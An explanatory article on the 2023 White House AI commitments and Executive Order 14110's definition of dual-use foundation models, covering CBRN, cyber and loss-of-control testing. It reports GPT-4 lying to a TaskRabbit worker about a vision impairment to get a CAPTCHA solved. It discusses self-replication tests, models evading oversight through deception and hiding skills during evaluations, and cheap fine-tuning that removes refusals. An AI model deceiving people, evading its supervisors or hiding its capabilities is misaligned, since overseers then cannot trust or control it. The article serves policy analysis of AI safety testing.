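# The AI risks named in the 2023 White House commitments and Executive Order 14110

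## US policy and AI testing before July 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary promises to the White House about the safety, security and trustworthiness of their systems. One was to test new models for risks ranging from biological weapons to bias. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It created a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model", for AI models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, or that could escape human control. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 took up part of its subject again.

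The main federal AI policy documents of 2022 and early 2023 focused on biased hiring software, careless use of personal data and medical tools that did not work. But OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for weapons knowledge and loss of control before releasing it in March 2023.

### What a promise and an order can bind

A voluntary commitment applies only to the companies that make it, and they agree to no penalty for breaking it. A law firm's briefing on the July announcement, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, notes the lack of any enforcement or compliance terms. The firm did see one legal route. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has treated some broken public promises as deceptive. A company that promised to test its models and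 then didn't could therefore face a case for misleading the public, if the commission chose to bring one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, thought this arrangement far too weak. In EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), its deputy director Caitriona Fitzgerald called for "meaningful, enforceable guardrails" from Congress and regulators.

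An executive order is a written directive in which the president sets policy, chiefly by instructing federal agencies. Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021) explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, yet American law accepts that power as part of the office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014), a requirement in an order may have the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. So a president can tell the Commerce Department to write testing guidelines, but needs a statute that allows the demand to make a private company hand over its test results. A later president can also cancel an order with a signature, as Trump did with Executive Order 14110.

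### Models and tests

A foundation model, such as GPT-4, is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in a large collection of internet text, then adjusted it towards answers that human raters preferred. The same model could draft an email, explain computer code or answer a question about chemistry. This breadth makes testing hard because nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask the model to do.

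Developers publish their test results in a system card (sometimes called a model card), a public report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, also included in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), is an early and detailed example.

Much of OpenAI's GPT-4 system card reports on red-teaming, structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or do harm. One test prompt in the card was a question about where to buy unlicensed guns, written as if it came from a gun-rights forum. An early version of GPT-4 began to name websites, but the released version refused to answer.

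CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and describes weapons or threats. Nerve gas is chemical and weaponised anthrax is biological. A "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, is radiological, and an atomic bomb is nuclear.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. It can include red-teaming, but its aim is to measure an ability, preferably against what people can do without the model. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, participants wrote plans for hypothetical attacks on one day, and some of them returned to those plans on a second day with a model to help. The researchers gave the model a false name so that participants would not know whose it was, and facilitators removed remarks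 in the plans that revealed the model's help. Such a comparison can estimate marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already cause with other tools, such as a search engine.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) came out in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, wrote it after a year of public consultation. It is a white paper, and its own disclaimer calls it "non-binding". Five principles make up its core:

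- Systems should be safe and effective.
- Algorithms should not discriminate.
- People should have control over data about them.
- People should know when an automated system affects them, and why it reached its result.
- People should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human being.

The office defined discrimination to include unjustified different treatment based on race, sex, religion, age, disability and many other traits, and wanted developers to check for such disparities before and after release. To protect privacy, it wanted companies to collect only the data strictly needed for a given purpose, with tighter limits for health, work, education, criminal justice and finance. Its examples of unreliable systems included a model that hundreds of hospitals had used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An independent study found that the model performed worse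 than its designer claimed and wore staff down with false alarms. Another example was a camera system in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off.

Weapons are at most a marginal concern in the Blueprint, which covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's "rights, opportunities, or access" to critical services. The White House counted safety among those services, so a chatbot that helped a poisoner would arguably fall within scope, but the Blueprint was plainly written with other systems in mind. Its appendix of covered systems includes predictive policing, tenant screening, credit scoring and benefits decisions. The entries closest to large-scale disaster are electrical grid controls and industrial emissions. The six panel discussions that informed the text concerned consumers, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, social welfare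 and health care. On national security, the disclaimer leaves the government's own defence and intelligence uses of AI to separate safeguards, but it does not address a member of the public who asks a commercial model about pathogens.

The Blueprint already included much of the testing method that the White House would later ask companies to use. Its chapter *Safe and Effective Systems* called for extensive tests before deployment, access for independent evaluators, attention to deliberate misuse, and a real possibility of not deploying a system at all. Testers were to copy the conditions of use as closely as they could and compare the results with the human procedure already in place. This method suited systems with a known job, such as a sepsis alarm. It was less well suited to foundation models, which have thousands of uses, many of which their developers never planned, and often no existing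 procedure to compare them with.

### The NIST framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress had meanwhile directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to produce guidance on managing AI risk. NIST began work in 2021, well before generative AI made headlines (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023), and published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI.

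NIST defined risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It divided risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify the setting and possible effects), measure, and manage. It left each organisation to set its own level of acceptable risk, so two companies could follow the framework, get the same test result, and make opposite decisions about release.

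NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The system is accurate and consistent, safe, able to withstand attacks and faults, and protective of privacy. The people responsible for it are open and accountable, users can find out how it works and what its output means, and it treats people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check. Reliability is the foundation for the other characteristics. The framework analyzes bias most closely, distinguishing bias in institutions, in data and calculations, and in human judgement. NIST also warned that AI can infer private facts about people or identify them from data that did not name them.

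None of the seven concerns weapons. The section on security does mention misuse of a model, but its examples are attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data and stolen models. NIST raised "catastrophic risks" once, in a passage on priorities, and there its advice was drastic: development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. It gave no example of a catastrophic risk and no test for finding one. It also conceded that guidance from before the framework could not "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI". (NIST is now revising the 2023 text, according to a notice on NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an online excerpt.)

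### What OpenAI tested in GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts to test it, eventually more than 50. The GPT-4 System Card covers twelve areas: false answers, harmful content, bias and unequal service, disinformation, weapons proliferation, privacy, cybersecurity, "risky emergent behaviors", interactions with other systems, economic effects, the acceleration of AI development, and overreliance on the model. OpenAI built automated measurements for hate speech and self-harm advice, had specialists probe the model for weapons and hacking risks, and asked expert forecasters about acceleration.

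The weapons tests covered all four CBRN fields. Red teamers researched a set of questions using GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the work, in some cases by several hours without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to non-experts. It also reported that answers were often too vague to use or contained mistakes that could delay an attacker, and that longer answers had more errors. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing make hard to get.

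This is a weak measure of marginal risk, although it does include a comparison against a baseline. The red teamers picked the questions themselves, "several hours" is imprecise, and nobody estimated how likely a user was to attempt such a thing. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) described such results as "rarely alarming in themselves", but treated them as evidence that people could trick the model into doing things its designers had tried to prevent.

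In cybersecurity, outside experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the code was short enough, but did poorly at writing programs to exploit them. It was more useful for deception. When given background on a target, it wrote realistic phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or access.

To assess the risk of loss of control, OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented cloud server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to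 do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution.

ARC found the earlier versions of GPT-4 that it tested ineffective at the overall task. It did not have the version that OpenAI released, which solved problems better and could handle longer texts, and it could not give the model extra training for the task. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both testing the released version and giving it this training, but released GPT-4 without either step.

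OpenAI also disclosed that its testers tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought its recruiting probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. On bias, the testers concentrated on what GPT-4 wrote about groups of people. They paid less attention to how it might allocate jobs or loans, which the Blueprint had focused on. For some high-stakes uses, such as decisions in law enforcement and asylum, OpenAI relied on a ban in its usage policies. Federal guidance and OpenAI's testing thus overlapped on privacy and false answers, but much less on weapons or hiring decisions.

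### The meeting of 4 May 2023

Seven weeks after GPT-4's release, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company Alphabet. Biden dropped by to stress that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. The official summary by the White House (2023) listed three main topics: the need for companies to be more open with policymakers and the public about their systems; the need to be able to evaluate and verify that those systems are safe, secure and effective; and the need to protect them from malicious actors and attacks.

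Officials asked the executives to follow the Blueprint and the NIST framework. They spoke of risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, attended, and the summary includes national security among the things AI could endanger, but it does not mention any type of weapon or list any tests. The executives agreed that safeguards needed more work and committed to "continue engaging with the Administration".

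That day's announcements included one concrete test. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to a public evaluation of AI systems at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas that summer, CFO Dive reported. In a statement quoted in GovCon Wire's *Vice President Kamala Harris, Tech Industry CEOs Meet to Discuss AI Safety*, Harris said companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, and that she looked forward to "the follow through and follow up in the weeks to come". Eleven weeks later, all four companies at the meeting were among the seven that made the July commitments.

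## July 2023: the five risk areas companies agreed to test

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. On safety, the companies promised to test their models and share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. On security, they promised to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that hold a model's abilities) and reward outsiders who report flaws. On trust, they promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study social harms, and support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

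In Commitment 1, the companies agreed to set up a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" to test major public releases of new models, partly with independent experts. They agreed to give "significant attention" to five risk areas.

### The five areas

The first area is biological, chemical and radiological risk, including the ways a model can "lower barriers to entry" for developing, designing, acquiring or using a weapon. To estimate this marginal risk, testers would compare non-specialists who have the model with others who have only a search engine and textbooks. Each stage would need its own test, since a model that explains well how a pathogen works may not help someone get an order past a supplier's checks. Asking a chatbot for a nerve gas recipe and recording the refusal would not be enough, because that shows only that a safeguard worked on one wording of the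 request, not what the model could do for someone who got around it.

This item leaves out nuclear weapons. The text gives no reason for the omission, and OpenAI had already put nuclear questions to GPT-4. The commitment's heading refers broadly to "national security concerns", so a company could count tests for nuclear risks towards it, but no company promised them by name. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly includes nuclear threats in its summary of the commitment. Executive Order 14110 added nuclear weapons three months later.

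For cyber capabilities, the companies agreed to examine how a model could help someone discover a software flaw, exploit it, and use it in an operation. Testers could give the model a program with a known flaw, then one whose flaws nobody has found, and ask for working attack code. To test operational use, they would need a practice network for the model to break into.

The White House attached a caveat only to this item, saying that cyber abilities could have "useful defensive applications" and "might be appropriate to include in a system". A model that finds holes in software can help a firm patch them as well as help a thief exploit them, and in commitment 8 the companies promised to support AI for "combating cyber threats". A high score on a hacking test therefore isn't a failure by itself. Whether it should count as one depends on who will get access to the model and whether defenders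 can act on its findings before attackers do, and the companies kept that judgement for themselves.

The third area is the "effects of system interaction and tool use", including a model's ability to operate physical machines. Testers have to examine the model together with whatever people connect it to, such as a web browser, an email account or a robot arm. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes an example from CNAS researcher Caleb Withers. Researchers had shown that a system running on GPT-4 could design, plan and carry out complex scientific experiments, some of which involved synthesising chemical weapons. Testing the chatbot alone might miss this kind of danger. But the item is vague, since "effects" could be almost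 anything, and customers keep connecting a model to new tools long after its release.

The fourth is the capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate". The Alignment Research Center had tried something close to this with GPT-4. A thorough test would break the task into steps: obtaining the model's own weights, renting and paying for a server, installing the copy, and keeping it running. The first step depends on the developer's security as much as on the model's skill, so the promise to guard weights also helps here. The item covers only what a model can do, not whether it would try to copy itself without instructions or deceive the people overseeing it. The third danger in the 2023 order, evasion of human control, is closer to that concern.

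The last area is "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination", the main concern of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Testers could check for bias by submitting the same CV under names that suggest different ethnic groups and comparing the model's recommendations, or by asking for a hundred stories about surgeons and counting how many of the surgeons are women. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, and the companies did not promise to run either. The words "such as" mean the category could also include other harms, like disinformation. Bias gets more space than weapons elsewhere in the text, where the companies also promised to discuss it in their public reports and to prioritise research on it.

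### What "significant attention" leaves open

WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) pointed out that the companies had not agreed on any common tests or benchmarks. An afternoon with one biologist and a year-long trial with hundreds of volunteers could both count as "significant attention."

The companies also did not agree on what to do with a bad result. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien assumed that test results would influence release decisions, but found no process for ensuring this. The companies had not promised to brief senior staff on the results before a decision. They had also not promised to give outside experts the final version of a model, rather than an earlier one that might still change in training. Lack of access to the final version had weakened the Alignment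 Research Center's work on GPT-4.

Commitment 1 calls for a testing regime "for" major public releases but sets no deadline for the testing. The White House fact sheet, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), is more specific, describing testing of AI systems "before their release". The introduction to the full text also says companies have a duty to make products safe before the public gets them.

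Wang and colleagues concluded that the text of the commitments gave no criteria clear enough to score companies against, so they wrote their own. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these apply to Commitment 1: whether a company did red-teaming with its own staff, whether it did so with outsiders, and whether the work covered the listed risks. The indicators make scoring possible, but a yes on the third doesn't show how thoroughly a company tested for those risks.

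Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection, thought the promise was harder than it looked. He called it "a pretty significant commitment" to have red-teamers try to break a model, find its weaknesses and then share their methods with other developers (Carrier Management, 2023). His description covers both commitments 1 and 2, because the sharing comes from the second.

The White House loosened the testing promise when more companies joined in September. The new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), commits signers to giving the five areas significant attention "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for a company like Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to pose a biological risk. But it also allows a company to decide that a risk is irrelevant before testing for it, even though the company doesn't yet know what a new general-purpose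 model can do.

### Public reports and the end date

In commitment 6, the companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public model release within scope. Each report would cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of the adversarial testing used to judge whether it was fit to deploy. Under commitment 1, they also agreed to disclose their red-teaming procedures in these reports.

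The companies agreed to report their evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but only to the extent that they are "responsible to publicly disclose". The exception is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a toxin could help someone else make one. But each company decides for itself what to withhold. If a report doesn't mention radiological weapons, readers can't tell whether the company found nothing, withheld what it found, or never tested for them. WilmerHale's attorneys added that the companies had not agreed how often to report or in how much detail.

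Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, defended the system on the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast. He said companies did not send their reports to the White House first because they had made "commitments to the public as well as to the president", and anyone could read the reports and hold the companies to their word. The host, Tammy Haddad, objected that people don't even read their privacy settings. Buchanan conceded this, but thought the model reports had attracted much more attention.

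The commitments have no fixed end date. The companies "intend" them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* called the timing an open question. European negotiators were still working on the EU's AI Act, China had recently issued rules on generative AI, and US legislators were still gathering information. The clause is not limited to American regulations, and it's unclear whether a law that required weapons tests but did not address bias would cover "substantially the same issues". The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not meet the condition because it brought no new regulation into force. Wang and colleagues note that nobody rescinded the commitments when the order was revoked.

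### Which models counted

The July promises about models applied only to generative models that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, so the companies had not promised new tests on the models they were already selling. The testing promise concerns public releases, so it also would not cover a model that a company kept for internal use.

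Tim Fist of CNAS noted that a future model only as capable as GPT-4 would fall outside the scope, and apparently so would systems built for a narrow purpose. The gap for narrow systems matters most for the first testing area. As an example of the dangers of AI in science, Withers mentioned that researchers had "inverted" a drug-discovery model so that it found thousands of potential chemical weapons. That model was not more powerful overall than GPT-4, so the commitments would not have required even a company that signed them to test it.

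In September the White House changed the yardstick to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Three later models show what difference this makes:

- **GPT-4o.** OpenAI released it in May 2024 as its new leading model. It was probably a step beyond both OpenAI's earlier models and its competitors' best, so both versions cover it.
- **GPT-4o mini.** This smaller, cheaper model followed in July 2024. It was weaker than GPT-4o, so the September version leaves it out, and so does the July version if the frontier means the best models on the market at the time.
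- **Amazon Nova Pro.** Amazon announced it in December 2024. It was far stronger than Titan, so the September version covers it. But Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already on sale, did better on most standard language tests. Nova Pro was therefore not beyond the industry frontier, and the July version leaves it out.

Whether Amazon had committed to testing Nova Pro depends on what "current" means. If it refers to the frontier on the day of signing, Nova Pro only had to be more powerful than the models of mid-2023. It probably was, in which case the July commitment applied. Under this reading, the commitment covers more and more models as the technology improves. If "current" refers to the frontier at the time of each release, the commitment covers only models more powerful than every competitor. The text doesn't specify which reading is correct or how to measure "overall" power.

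The September version also has a weakness. A company with a modest model must test each improvement on it, while the market leader can release a model slightly below its own best, but above everyone else's, without testing it. It is unclear from either text whether the new wording also bound the seven July signers. Amazon, at least, did not use the narrower reading to avoid testing. In an email response published by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, the company discussed its commitments and then described "extensive in-house testing across a range of threat domains" for the Nova models.

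### Who signed and who wrote the text

The scope probably changed because of who was joining. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies that joined on 12 September 2023 as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. None of them had a general-purpose model as strong as GPT-4, and some were mainly in other businesses, such as chips or data labelling. Under the July wording, most would have promised to test models they were unlikely ever to build.

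Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. A year earlier, Seamans had noted in *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House* that Apple and Elon Musk's xAI were not among the signers. xAI is not among the sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues scored.

Public accounts of the drafting give little detail. According to Buchanan, officials brought the chief executives to the White House in May 2023 to discuss the need for voluntary commitments, then "worked with them on those commitments". He said the companies returned in July. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* describes the process as "coordinated by the White House". Common Sense Media, which later hired Biden's deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, said in *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025) that he led the government's side. The White House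 reported that it had consulted 20 other governments and that, after the May meeting, it held another on cybersecurity at the companies' request.

Former President Barack Obama took part in the administration's wider AI work. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) reports, citing an aide, that he met industry leaders and pressed them on national security, bias and discrimination. The article is mainly about the October order, and the aide did not credit him with any wording in the July text.

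None of this shows who proposed the five testing areas or who left out nuclear weapons. All five correspond to subjects in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, and WilmerHale's attorneys observed that many AI companies already practised red-teaming. The leading developers may largely have promised to continue what they were doing. But officials could have taken the list from the published card, so the resemblance is weak evidence about who wrote it.

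### How analysts read the list

Several analysts read the five risk areas mainly as a list of dangerous capabilities. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, strongly supported the promise to test for "bio, cyber, self-replication, and so on" but did not mention bias. Ee and O'Brien thought the emphasis on safety and security gave prominence to national security, which the NIST framework often placed alongside privacy and fairness.

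The CNAS researchers liked the choice of companies. Fist wrote that the seven included most of those with the expertise and computing power to build a frontier model, but he wanted a way for them to prove that they had kept their word. His colleague Michael Depp warned that red-teaming would take very broad expertise, because AI was adding to the existing problems of weapons and hacking. Paul Scharre, the think tank's director of studies, saw a "gaping hole" in how the commitments treated released model weights. Testing a model before release is much less useful if anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. Meta had published its Llama 2 model days earlier, and within a day someone had put an uncensored version of one variant online.

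Others concentrated on enforcement. Fortune (2023) pointed out that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the commitment was "toothless" and that everything would go on "essentially as normal". Common Dreams reported that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint, wanted further action but thought voluntary efforts helped show that guardrails are not "the end of the world or even the end of innovation".

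Ee and O'Brien were unsure whether the commitments would lead to regulation or hinder it. The White House had called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and was already drafting an executive order.

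## October 2023: how the order defined a dual-use foundation model

In July 2023, companies promised to test models more powerful than the existing ones. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October, instead singled out models by the harm they could cause or help people cause. Section 3(k) calls them "dual-use foundation models". The order required companies that developed them to report to the government, and required NIST to write red-teaming guidelines, especially for these models.

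"Dual-use" is an older security term for things with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as nuclear technology, or software that can test a network's defences or break into it. Almost any capable AI model is dual-use in that sense. In Lenhart, Adams and colleagues' *Lineage Entries*, Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society points out that the White House used the term more narrowly, for large general models with a few abilities that matter to national security.

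### The five elements

A model had to meet five conditions to fall under section 3(k):

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It "generally uses self-supervision".
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

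Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" for any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to many tasks, according to Lenhart and colleagues. The order kept much of that wording but did not explain how broad the data must be. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a July white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several research groups, had suggested treating data as broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, as a general collection of web pages does but a set of weather records does not. The paper added that this idea might still be too vague for regulation, and that a regulator could list particular types of model instead.

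A self-supervised model learns by predicting parts of its training data from other parts, so nobody has to label the examples. GPT-4's training to predict the next word is the standard example. Stanford's definition used "generally" to describe foundation models as a class, but the order applies it to the individual model, which presumably has to learn mostly in this way. A future model that learned mainly by trial and error could arguably fall outside the order's definition.

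The only figure in the definition is its minimum of "tens of billions" of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 2 came in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The largest clearly meets this minimum and the smallest doesn't, but the 13-billion version depends on whether "tens" starts at ten or twenty. Size is also only a rough guide to ability, because developers can improve a small model with better data or train it on a larger model's answers. Two models that can provide the same information about weapons could therefore be classified differently.

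The requirement that a model be applicable across a wide range of contexts excludes specialised systems, even dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues had also excluded them, because they thought narrower rules would suit such systems better. One of their examples, a drug-discovery model that researchers had repurposed to find chemical weapons, would fail this requirement. The order's separate compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences, such as DNA, probably would not have covered that model either, because it worked with small chemical molecules.

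The wording about security and public health in the last condition comes almost unchanged from the federal definition of critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which the order cites two definitions earlier. That statute covers a power grid or water system only if its loss would have a "debilitating" impact, while the order required only a "serious risk" for an AI model. The order also didn't define "high levels of performance", so it was unclear whether a model would qualify if it were far better than an ordinary criminal with a search engine but far worse than a weapons scientist.

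### Examples, modifications and safeguards

The order introduces the three dangers it names, CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, with the words "such as by". This makes them examples, so the government could have applied the definition to other threats. A model that could manipulate markets well enough to start a bank run might qualify as a risk to economic security. But American courts often read general words in light of the examples that accompany them, so a company could have argued that any new danger had to be of a similar kind and scale. Singh notes that officials did not base the definition on disinformation, privacy leaks, job losses or discrimination, and dealt with these elsewhere in the order.

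An open list can cover capabilities that nobody predicted when it was written. Anderljung and colleagues had considered letting an expert regulator revise a list of dangerous capabilities over time, but warned that regulators might keep expanding it until it overburdened developers. Section 3(k) does not specify who decides what else belongs on the list.

The second choice was to include models that someone could easily modify to make dangerous. Paul Scharre explains the reason in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Training a foundation model can take thousands of advanced chips and tens of millions of dollars, but modifying one afterwards may cost only a few hundred dollars. Companies often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a little further training can remove the refusals. Without this clause, a developer could have truthfully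 said that its model was harmless at release, even if someone made it dangerous a day or so later.

The order didn't specify how cheap or quick a modification must be to count as easy, or who must be able to make it. Anyone with the right skills can retrain a model whose weights are public, which is one reason the definition worried developers of open models. When a company keeps the weights private, outsiders can make only the changes it allows, though an employee or someone who stole the weights could do more.

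Finally, under the last sentence of section 3(k), a model meets the definition even if it has "technical safeguards" that try to stop users from exploiting its unsafe capabilities. A developer could not take a model out of the category by training it to refuse or by filtering its answers. But if the developer had kept virology papers out of the training data and the model really knew no virology, it would have no unsafe capability for a safeguard to block, unless someone could easily put the knowledge back.

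*The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Bruce Reed, reports that members at a cabinet meeting in the summer of 2023 tried out ChatGPT, and that one asked it to make a bioweapon, which it couldn't do. That result would be very weak evidence of whether a model met the definition in section 3(k), because a refusal looks much the same whether or not the model is capable of answering.

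### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

A model meets the first example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use a CBRN weapon. Helping with any one of these four stages is enough. The July commitment also concerned barriers to entry. In the order, the White House widened the item by adding nuclear weapons and narrowed it by adding the words "substantially" and "non-experts".

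The most convincing evidence would again come from comparing novices with and without the model, this time using a version that does not refuse. Researchers would need to test laboratory work as well as written plans, since a novice can have a good protocol and still ruin the experiment. For nuclear weapons, a clear explanation of the physics might not help much, because the hardest part for most people would be getting enriched uranium or plutonium.

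Even a well-run trial would not settle what "substantially" means. Suppose 2 in 100 novices complete a step with a search engine and 6 in 100 complete it with the model. The model has tripled the success rate, but 94 in 100 still fail. Whether that is substantial depends partly on how many people would try and how many deaths one success could cause. The order gives no figure for either.

The term "non-experts" is just as loose, since a chemist with a doctorate may be a beginner in virology. A model that helped a trained virologist make a pathogen more lethal would not fit this example, although the definition could still cover it because the example is introduced with "such as by". Officials evidently did not know which models might qualify, since section 4.4 gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to report on the types of model that might present CBRN risks.

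### Cyberattacks

The cyber example covers "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" that could hit "a wide range" of targets. A model does not fit this example if it finds flaws but cannot exploit them, or if it writes attack code only after a person has pointed out the flaw. Being able to write convincing phishing emails would not be enough either, at least under the ordinary meaning of a software vulnerability.

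Testers could show that a model met the description by giving it different kinds of unfamiliar programs, such as a web browser, office router firmware and pump control software, with no hints about where to look. They would record how often it found a flaw and turned it into a working attack, and how much human help it needed. One success against an obscure program would be weak evidence. But a single flaw in software that millions of organisations use could also expose "a wide range" of targets, and it is unclear whether the drafters meant many kinds of target or just many targets.

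The order also did not define "powerful". The word could refer to the damage an attack does, the strength of the defences it gets through, or how long it goes unnoticed. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed a higher threshold in their own list of dangers, which specified "unprecedented" offensive abilities that could cause catastrophic harm.

Section 3(k) omits the July commitment's caveat about defensive uses, so a model could count as a dual-use foundation model even if its developer sold it only to security teams. Elsewhere in the order, though, Biden told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects that used AI defensively, to find and fix flaws in government systems.

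### Evasion of human control

The third example is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Deception could mean giving a supervisor a false account of what a program did, and obfuscation could mean writing code so tangled that a reviewer misses what it does.

The word "permitting" leaves unclear who evades whom. The usual reading is that the model escapes the people in charge of it. But the words could also describe a person who uses a model to hide something from a regulator, such as the purpose of a chemical purchase. The drafters may not have intended this second reading, but the wording allows it.

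Anderljung and colleagues worried about future systems with both the ability and the propensity to deceive their users. Section 3(k) concerns only how well a model performs, so the ability is enough. A model that skilfully misled its supervisors when testers told it to would count, but one that often tried on its own and was always caught probably would not. The deception also has to defeat control or oversight, so bluffing at poker would not count.

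Testers could give a supervised model a forbidden side task, such as copying a file, and count how often it finishes without the supervisor noticing. They could then question it about what it had done. Good results would be hard to trust, because a model skilled at deceiving people might also hide that skill during a test. Stan Adams of the Wikimedia Foundation raises this problem in his entry for Lenhart and colleagues on the EU's guidelines for general-purpose models. Regulators there also need to know what a model can do.

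The example of evading human control covers only evasion through deception or obfuscation. If a model openly locked its operators out of a server, it would have deceived nobody, and the government would have had to rely on the open-ended phrase "such as by", or perhaps on the cyber example, to bring it under the definition. Section 3(k) also omits self-replication, which the companies had promised in July to test for. It appears only in the order's interim reporting list.

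### GPT-4 under the definition

GPT-4 easily meets three of the conditions because it was trained on internet data, learned by predicting the next word, and has many uses. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's parameter count, but its predecessor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, so GPT-4 almost certainly had enough to meet the order's minimum.

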